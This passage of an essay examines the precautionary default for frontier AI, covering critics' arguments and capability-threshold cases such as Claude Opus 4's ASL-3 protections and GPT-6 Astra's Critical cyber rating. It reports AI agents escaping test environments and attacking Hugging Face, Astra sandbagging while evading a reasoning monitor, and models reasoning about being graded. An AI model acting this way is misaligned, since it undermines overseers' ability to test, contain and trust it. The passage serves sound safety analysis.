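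Even if LeCun is right about the cause, an accident that the developer could have prevented still does damage. Forlini reports that a safety researcher at OpenAI also blamed the laboratories' poor understanding of cybersecurity, and saw it as one of the main reasons AI may cause "great harm to the world". The researcher and LeCun agree on the cause but draw opposite conclusions about how much to worry.

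The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about human extinction by 2030, but he also thinks that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks. It is better to apply the test to one harm at a time, because someone who dismisses the risk of extinction may still be careful about cyberattacks.

### Resilience instead of restriction

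Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, propose a detailed alternative to restriction. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, meaning that society should get better at withstanding and recovering from harm. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean trivial. They expect effects that nobody can foresee, and want institutions that can react to them instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

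In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thinks its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary regulation, including limits on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that misuse is different from adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a slow organisation to reorganise around a new tool. In their view, whether misuse leads to disaster depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well people prepare.

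Their main objection to restriction is that it won't last. Controls on nuclear weapons were very costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and models with public weights are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep a capability from spreading would have to restrict public weights, then online access to capable models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, and the damage would be greater if nobody had invested in other defences.

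Critics of the assumption also cite the history of encryption and internet worms. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. After the first internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, the lasting remedies were faster patching, better browsers and operating systems, and rewards for people who reported flaws. Critics also point out that an attacker seeking biological weapons still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders of synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker used AI.

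Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution, but they say it needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm, especially if a less restrictive measure would work. They consider evaluations before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that worms and viruses completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and that government action might have reduced the harm.

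A developer can accept most of this argument and still keep the precautionary default. The essay is mainly about what governments may impose, and a company that holds back its own model for three months hasn't bypassed a legislature. If hospitals and power companies use those months to fix their systems, the delay adds to resilience. Restriction and resilience compete when money or political attention is short, but each often makes the other more useful.

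Resilience has to exist before anyone can rely on it. In his 2025 *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan summed up the world's preparation for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." The reply to Thompson calls the government's record on resilience underwhelming and lists schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that lack defences. A developer deciding whether to release a model this month has to consider the defences that hospitals have now. Resilience also helps less against sabotage inside a laboratory, which the developer's own monitoring and access controls would have to catch.

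Kapoor and Narayanan do well on the test for dismissal. They chose not to put probabilities on their forecasts, but they tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like normal technology, and they make reducing uncertainty a central aim of policy. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but are asking the wrong question about a technology that could change what it means to be human. The blogger still thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, arguing that because AI is not normal, Western countries must not slow down their defences while their adversaries get better at attacking.

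### When similar systems already exist

One argument against the assumption is that developers should judge a system by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other systems and tools already make possible. If a developer withholds a model that can find flaws in software when anyone can download another that does it nearly as well, the public loses the benefits and gets little protection. Anthropic's safety policy allows for this argument to some extent.

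Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of automated programs that search for software flaws. For years, these programs have worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them for free. They ended up improving security because defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether the extra ability of language models calls for extraordinary measures if society has already adapted to such a large increase in ability.

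The break-even formula from the previous section can include this. Let *s* be the share of the loss that would happen anyway because of other systems. A precaution can then prevent only part of the remaining 1 − *s*, and the break-even probability becomes

*p*\* = *C* / (*e*(1 − *s*)*L*).

If 90% of the loss in the earlier example would happen anyway, the threshold rises from 0.4% to 4%, and if all of it would happen anyway, no precaution is worth taking.

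This is a sound objection to some restrictions, but *s* is hard to estimate, and a developer who wants to release has a reason to overestimate it. It should also be low for a frontier model, since few other systems can do the same things. That may be true for only a few months, but that is long enough for the developer to fix a serious flaw or for someone else to exploit it.

The argument also goes wrong when every developer uses it. If ten releases in a row each raise the total risk by 10% over the previous level, each developer can truthfully say that they added little, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high. Comparing each release with a fixed starting point would show the increase.

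Marginal risk is much less relevant to loss of control. The older flaw-finding programs did not break into another company without being told to. A model that might sabotage its own developer's research is also no less dangerous because a competitor's model might do the same.

### What delay costs

A precaution that keeps a useful system from people can lead to deaths that are easy to overlook because they seem normal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his work on existential risk, has made this argument about superintelligence, where the possible benefit is largest. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will die fairly soon without the operation.

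In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Calling the probability of that *x*, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97.1%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off falls to 33.3%.

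He then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a price, because about one person in 40 dies each year in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times for different starting risks:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
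| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

In the row for 10% progress, every delay ends when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to roughly 19%. On these assumptions, that is the best time to launch, because another year of research would reduce the risk by a little under two percentage points, and an average person would lose about as much by risking an ordinary death during that year.

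Few people would accept that gamble, and some of the model's assumptions explain why. In the basic model, the thousandth extra year of life counts as much as the first. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3% per year, the best delay rises from 8.1 months to 2.6 years, given a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the discount changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching.

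Bostrom's most important assumption is to consider only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he said he would not argue that this view is correct or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. His 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk and future generations also count.

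Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected in the same discussion that the calculation leaves out much of what living people care about, including their children's happiness and the world not ending. One critic pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. The mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as a case for accelerationism, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances.

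Bostrom's paper is a weaker objection to the precautionary default than the 97% figure makes it seem. Under many of his settings, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That plan is compatible with withholding a finished model for testing, although he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. His approach and the default clearly conflict when the risk is small and research is slow. At a 5% chance of extinction and 10% yearly progress, launching immediately is the best choice in his basic model, but a developer following the default would not do so.

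The benefits Bostrom describes would come from superintelligence, which might cure ageing, and not from the next commercial model. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, but delaying a coding assistant by three months would matter on that scale only if it also delayed superintelligence by about three months.

### Rules for uses instead of models

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, popularized the phrase "permissionless innovation". He argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. This reverses the precautionary burden of proof. One argument for this approach is that nobody can name in advance all the useful things a rule requiring permission would prevent, so the people who would benefit can't speak up for them.

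The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that regulators developed their risk-management frameworks for an older kind of AI that analysed large data sets, and that these frameworks don't suit large language models. AEI also warns that precaution can distort priorities, justify protectionism and hold back innovation. It prefers case-based regulation of specific applications to general rules.

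This argument is strong when the harm comes from a particular use. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is a matter for health regulators, who know how to recognize it. Requiring a developer to prove in advance that a general-purpose model is safe in every use would be unworkable.

But some of the gravest harms don't involve an application that a regulator could examine. A person building a weapon won't register the project, and a model could sabotage its developer's experiments before anyone has sold a product based on it. AEI itself notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires extensive tests before approving a drug and keeps monitoring it afterwards, because nobody can know all the consequences at release. So rules for particular uses can coexist with a safety-first default, provided the default is limited to the few models that might cause disaster.

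### Power and present harms

Rules that require expensive evidence of safety favour companies that can afford it. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, call bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups. Kapoor and Narayanan share part of this worry. According to one summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they think trying to keep AI from most people concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

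Applying the default only to frontier models reduces the burden on small companies, most of which don't train such models. These companies still lose out if frontier developers stop publishing weights that others could build on. Voluntary caution can also concentrate power. A laboratory that withholds a model from the public may still use it internally or share it with selected partners, keeping its advantages from everyone else. Precautions against misuse by outsiders also don't prevent the laboratory itself from misusing the model.

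The objection that private companies have too much power over the future can be an argument for or against caution, depending on the alternative being considered. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in the magazine Current Affairs, also raises this objection and concludes that such products should not exist. A cautious developer could answer part of the objection by letting outsiders examine withheld models and by applying its limits to its own staff.

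Critics on the left and the right also complain that talk of catastrophe crowds out harms that are already happening. Marcus thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse. Attention is limited, and a legislator who spends a year on extinction has less time for fraud or for chatbots that harm children. But precautions often help with both current and catastrophic harms. A developer who monitors how people use a model can catch scammers as well as would-be poisoners, and the skills used to test for rare dangers are useful for common ones. The objection is a fair criticism of particular budgets and campaigns, but it gives a developer no reason to skip testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

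### Do the warnings serve the companies?

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed a distinction from the history of alcohol prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers profited from. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he cast sincere campaigners against AI as the Baptists and those who exploit the hysteria as the bootleggers. Other writers have since made a similar charge against the AI companies. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings about extinction can advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

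Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes three versions of the charge that AI companies promote fears about AI for their own benefit, and he thinks all three are clearly false (*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026). The first is that the companies are hyping their products, since software clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. The second is that they want to distract people from present harms. The third is that they hope for regulation that only a few large firms could satisfy.

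Alexander's best evidence is that people with nothing to sell say the same things. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Hinton and Bengio are also worried. Alexander claims that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is odd in Hinton's case because he worked at Google until 2023. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

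Some people have also issued warnings at their own expense. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his equity would have vested. LeCun called the executives' warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which also suggests that such warnings can work against the interests of those who issue them.

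This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but companies may still benefit from them. An executive can believe in the danger and also notice that warning about it impresses investors, or support a sensible rule that happens to burden a competitor. Self-interest can also motivate people to argue against the warnings. LeCun runs an AI company and Andreessen invests in AI companies, so both would lose money if governments regulated AI much more strictly.

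Whether a model can help somebody make a nerve agent doesn't depend on the motives of the person giving the warning, but motives do affect how much anyone should trust a company's own account of its tests. If the company might gain from exaggerating a danger or playing it down, outsiders need access to the evidence.

### What would make the cautious relax?

Advocates of caution should answer the same two questions. Andreessen's demand for a falsifiable hypothesis applies to them, as does Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where supporters of restriction would stop. Would they ban public weights, require approval for each release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries? If they don't answer, people can reasonably expect them to demand more restrictions as capabilities grow.

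Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no time limit, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses. This condition for lifting the ban concerns the people who would build the system, so no result from testing a present-day model would satisfy it. For today's developers, the ban therefore works like a permanent rule.

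Forecasts of disaster can also be hard to test by waiting. Coxon said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Constantin reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Even if the true chance is 15%, ten years would most likely pass without a catastrophe, so surviving them would hardly refute the estimate. Anyone checking such a forecast has to look for earlier evidence, such as whether models behave worse as they become more capable.

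The worst habit on the cautious side is to count every test result as bad news, treating misbehavior as evidence of danger and good behavior as a possible sign that the model is hiding something. A model might really hide something, and then passing the test means little, because *d* in the formula above is close to zero. But someone who raises this possibility should be able to describe a test that a deceptive model would probably fail, and should worry somewhat less when a model passes it. Someone who can't describe such a test even in principle may still have good grounds for opposing the model, but is no longer defending a default assumption that evidence can overturn.

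## When the assumption takes effect: capability thresholds and models that cannot be ruled safe

No developer could release a model if they first had to disprove every imaginable harm. Developers who follow the precautionary default therefore pick a short list of grave dangers and decide in advance how capable a model would have to be to make each one serious. The default takes effect when a model gets so close to one of those levels that the developer can't tell whether the model has reached it.

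### From threat model to decision

The process begins with a threat model, which describes how a particular harm could happen and what makes it difficult today. For biological weapons, OpenAI considers a novice who wants to produce a known pathogen. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on testing that model, a lack of laboratory skill is probably one of the main obstacles for such a person. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning scientists learn it through practice and seldom write it down.

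A capability threshold then defines how much ability would be too much. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The framework sets two thresholds in each of three areas. "High" ability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while "Critical" ability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

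| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or invents and carries out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal |
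| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Next, testers try to find out whether the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets a score for each one beforehand. A model that reaches that score may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI can follow these tests with slower work, such as expert interviews or laboratory studies. An attacker would try to get around the model's refusals, so testers use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available.

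The results determine which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for those rated Critical, because a model that can break into hardened systems is dangerous even before release. Under the April 2025 framework, Critical capability required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

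### Proving a danger and failing to rule it out

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some ideal test, and real tests show only that its score would be between 45 and 70. The score could be on either side of 60, so a developer who waits for proof of danger adds no safeguards, while one who has to rule the danger out does. They disagree only when the range includes the threshold. If the range were 30 to 50, neither would add safeguards, and if it were 65 to 80, both would.

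The two rules also give developers different incentives for testing. If developers need safeguards only once danger is proven, they can avoid them by testing badly, because bad tests leave a wide range that will rarely lie entirely above 60. Requiring developers to rule out the danger gives them a reason to test well, since they can avoid safeguards only by narrowing the range until all of it is below 60. The second rule loses this advantage if developers treat a low score from a weak test as the top of the range.

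Anthropic explained in 2025 that its policy required stronger protections both for models that had reached a capability threshold and for models it had not yet determined were "sufficiently far below" one. OpenAI's framework left more to judgment. Its Safety Advisory Group could conclude that a model was below the High capability threshold if its automated test results stayed below the indicative scores. But OpenAI also committed to starting work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it had.

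### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Before May 2025, all of the company's models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. A model crossed the threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

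Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous model, was far enough below this threshold to stay under ASL-2. But it improved on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to prepare the stronger protections for its next leading model whether or not that model would need them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 also improved but did not come near the threshold.

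Anthropic said that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and activated the standard as a precaution. It ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4. Anthropic presented ASL-3 as more protection than it was sure the model needed. Under the wording of its policy, however, being unable to show that the model was far enough below the capability threshold was sufficient reason to apply the standard.

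Under ASL-3, separate language models check users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences. Someone making a weapon would need help repeatedly over a long period, so a single leaked fact matters much less. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and could exempt vetted organisations from some of the filters. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are large files, this limit makes them slow to steal.

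The filters sometimes block harmless questions and use extra computing power, though Anthropic expected the added cost to be moderate. Since customers still got the model, this precaution was far less disruptive than withholding it would have been. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. The evidence about its biological abilities was mixed. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that on 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, the model did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting.

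SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave the model ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The model answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help people considerably, especially graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

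OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High. It treated the model as High anyway, which required safeguards against misuse and stricter security, because earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each improvement might look minor, but several together could push a model past it. This approach avoids the problem with marginal risk described earlier, in which every developer can truthfully say that their own release added little.

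Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI still had not settled the question. It again treated a model as High in biology "precautionarily", this time the new and much more capable GPT-6 Astra, and said that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

### Trials with novices

A model can answer questions about laboratory work without enabling anyone to do it, so researchers have also run trials that compare people who have a model with people who don't. In one trial, described in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The difference was large, but the groups were small and the participants only had to write a plan.

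*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation, of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic material, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Four of the 77 with language models completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

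The people with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without them, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models' effect may therefore have been anything from cutting people's chances of success by about a quarter to more than doubling them.

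This result is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn a typical novice into a competent virologist within weeks. It also suggests that Anthropic's planning trial was a poor guide to practical success. But so few people finished the practical trial that it could easily have missed a real effect on completion. Four people with models finished, compared with five without them. Even if ten with models had finished, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

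These results give little support to the 2025 decisions if the standard is proof of danger, but a developer who had to rule out the danger could still defend them, because a range that extends to 2.62 doesn't exclude meaningful help. Anthropic and OpenAI also had to decide before the results existed. This delay is a wider problem because models improve while researchers run their trials. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it called the laboratory evidence ambiguous and noted that more powerful models are often available by the time such studies end.

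### Astra

OpenAI's models approached its cybersecurity thresholds more quickly. In December 2025 the company warned that its coming models would probably pose a "high" risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. The company had reached its conclusion only the night before.

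OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The capability threshold did not cause all of that summer's delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an attack that did not involve Astra. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

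OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. That score may be too high, because the model could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

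OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it broke through the protections of a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual security features. It adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took no more than 12 hours to find a way to take over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

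An outside test by the security company Irregular was less clear-cut. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against fully hardened targets. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's published experiments covered one browser and one operating system. A strict reader could therefore have argued that Astra had not quite met that part of the definition, but OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of the higher rating.

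OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with its strongest cyber functions restricted. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary users could have it review code for security problems but not create exploits. A small group of testers got access to more advanced functions, with other trusted defenders to follow. The model refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI added monitoring for unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

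The August pause was narrower than the 2025 framework's wording suggests. The framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But some Astra training continued in August, and on August 18 OpenAI still described the update as future work. In OpenAI's defense, it set new requirements and stopped whatever failed to meet them. But it was writing those requirements when it already had the model, and stricter ones would have delayed its own product.

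### The UK test of Astra

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published further evidence about Astra in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The institute's researchers built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. They designed it to be secure and did not deliberately plant a way in, so a model had to find its own.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break in, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and GPT-6 Astra Critical, so the test results divided the two models in the same way as OpenAI's ratings.

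The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The results are strong evidence of what Astra can do without its safeguards, but they don't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company.

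OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability, and 25 days later it had enough evidence to confirm the rating. If it had waited for confirmation, work with Astra could have continued under the older controls during that time. The delay would have been short, but the company was still learning how easily its agents could escape.

In biology, by contrast, developers still lacked confirmation after more than a year. Part of the reason is that cyber capabilities are easier to test, since a working exploit demonstrates the ability that worries people and a computer can check it within seconds. Researchers cannot responsibly ask novices to make a biological weapon, so they use substitute tasks and argue about how well these represent the real one. It is much easier to treat the precautionary default as provisional when someone can test the danger directly.

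### Tests that miss what a model can do

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the testers did not draw the ability out. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. For example, partway through SecureBio's tests, ChatGPT agent apparently began to answer after one short step of about 15 seconds instead of a long series of searches and calculations. It then scored below the older o3 on some of the tests. Similarly, anyone who had stopped the browser experiment after a day would have concluded that Astra could not do the task.

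A model could also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

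The model followed instructions to sandbag in these experiments, so they don't show that it does so on its own. But OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored, and warned that signs of such awareness limit what can be concluded from its safety tests. Sandbagging could not have produced Astra's successful attacks, so it doesn't undermine the Critical rating. But the possibility of sandbagging makes Astra's low scores elsewhere less reassuring, including those OpenAI used to conclude that Astra was not Critical in biology.

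Testing can also cause harm. The attack on Hugging Face took place while OpenAI's agents were working on a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at that point. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered. If a developer tightens containment only after a model has crossed a threshold, the tests that detect the crossing run under the weaker controls.

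### Where to draw the line

Even with perfect testing, someone has to decide which score signals danger. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, ChatGPT agent beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but not the 80% that the experts' most common answers would have earned. Whether this result was alarming depended on which of those two scores it was compared with.

By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used four tests to judge whether a model had High capability in biology. Because Astra often refused to answer, the company also calculated an adjusted score that counted every refusal as correct.

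| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on two tests, or three when refusals were counted as successes. Counting them this way is a reasonable guard against underestimating a model, but it also means that training a model to refuse more often can make it look more capable. OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in some scores to this effect. A test that nearly every new model passes can't help a developer rule out danger, and OpenAI was considering retiring its tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols because models may now do so well on them that the tests no longer distinguish between models.

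The thresholds for Critical biological ability are even less certain. OpenAI used four tests of skills related to designing new pathogens, and admitted that setting a threshold was difficult for three of them. It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. On the fourth test, predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a preliminary threshold of 0.600. If the experts had preferred 0.5, Astra would have crossed it. Anthropic faces the same difficulty because it requires a model to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold, and somebody has to decide how far is sufficient.

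A wider safety margin places safeguards on more of the dangerous models, but also on more of the harmless ones. As the break-even formula implies, the margin should depend on how burdensome those safeguards are. A wide margin makes sense when it leads to a filter on questions about pathogens, as with Opus 4, but is harder to justify when it leads to a halt in development.

### Dangers that are not on the list

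A model can only reach a threshold for a danger that the developer has chosen to track. OpenAI's framework tracks a danger if it meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify how the ability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
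- **Net new:** people could not already cause this harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it.

Some filter like this is necessary, for the same reason that defenders of precaution limit it to credible threats. Severity and plausibility are sensible conditions, but measurability is much harder to defend because it excludes the dangers that developers understand least. Uncertainty counts in favour of safeguards only once a danger is on the list, and a danger that nobody knows how to test for is left off.

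OpenAI puts some of these dangers on a second list, "Research Categories", which includes sandbagging, the ability to undermine safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI promises to study these categories and suggests possible responses, but the categories have no High or Critical thresholds that would stop a release. For self-replication, it suggests moving the category to the tracked list.

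Sabotage is also poorly covered. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement would need stronger security controls, but that rating alone would not require OpenAI to show that the model can be trusted with the research it is speeding up. The framework does suggest a report on misalignment safeguards if a highly capable model can also carry out long plans without human direction.

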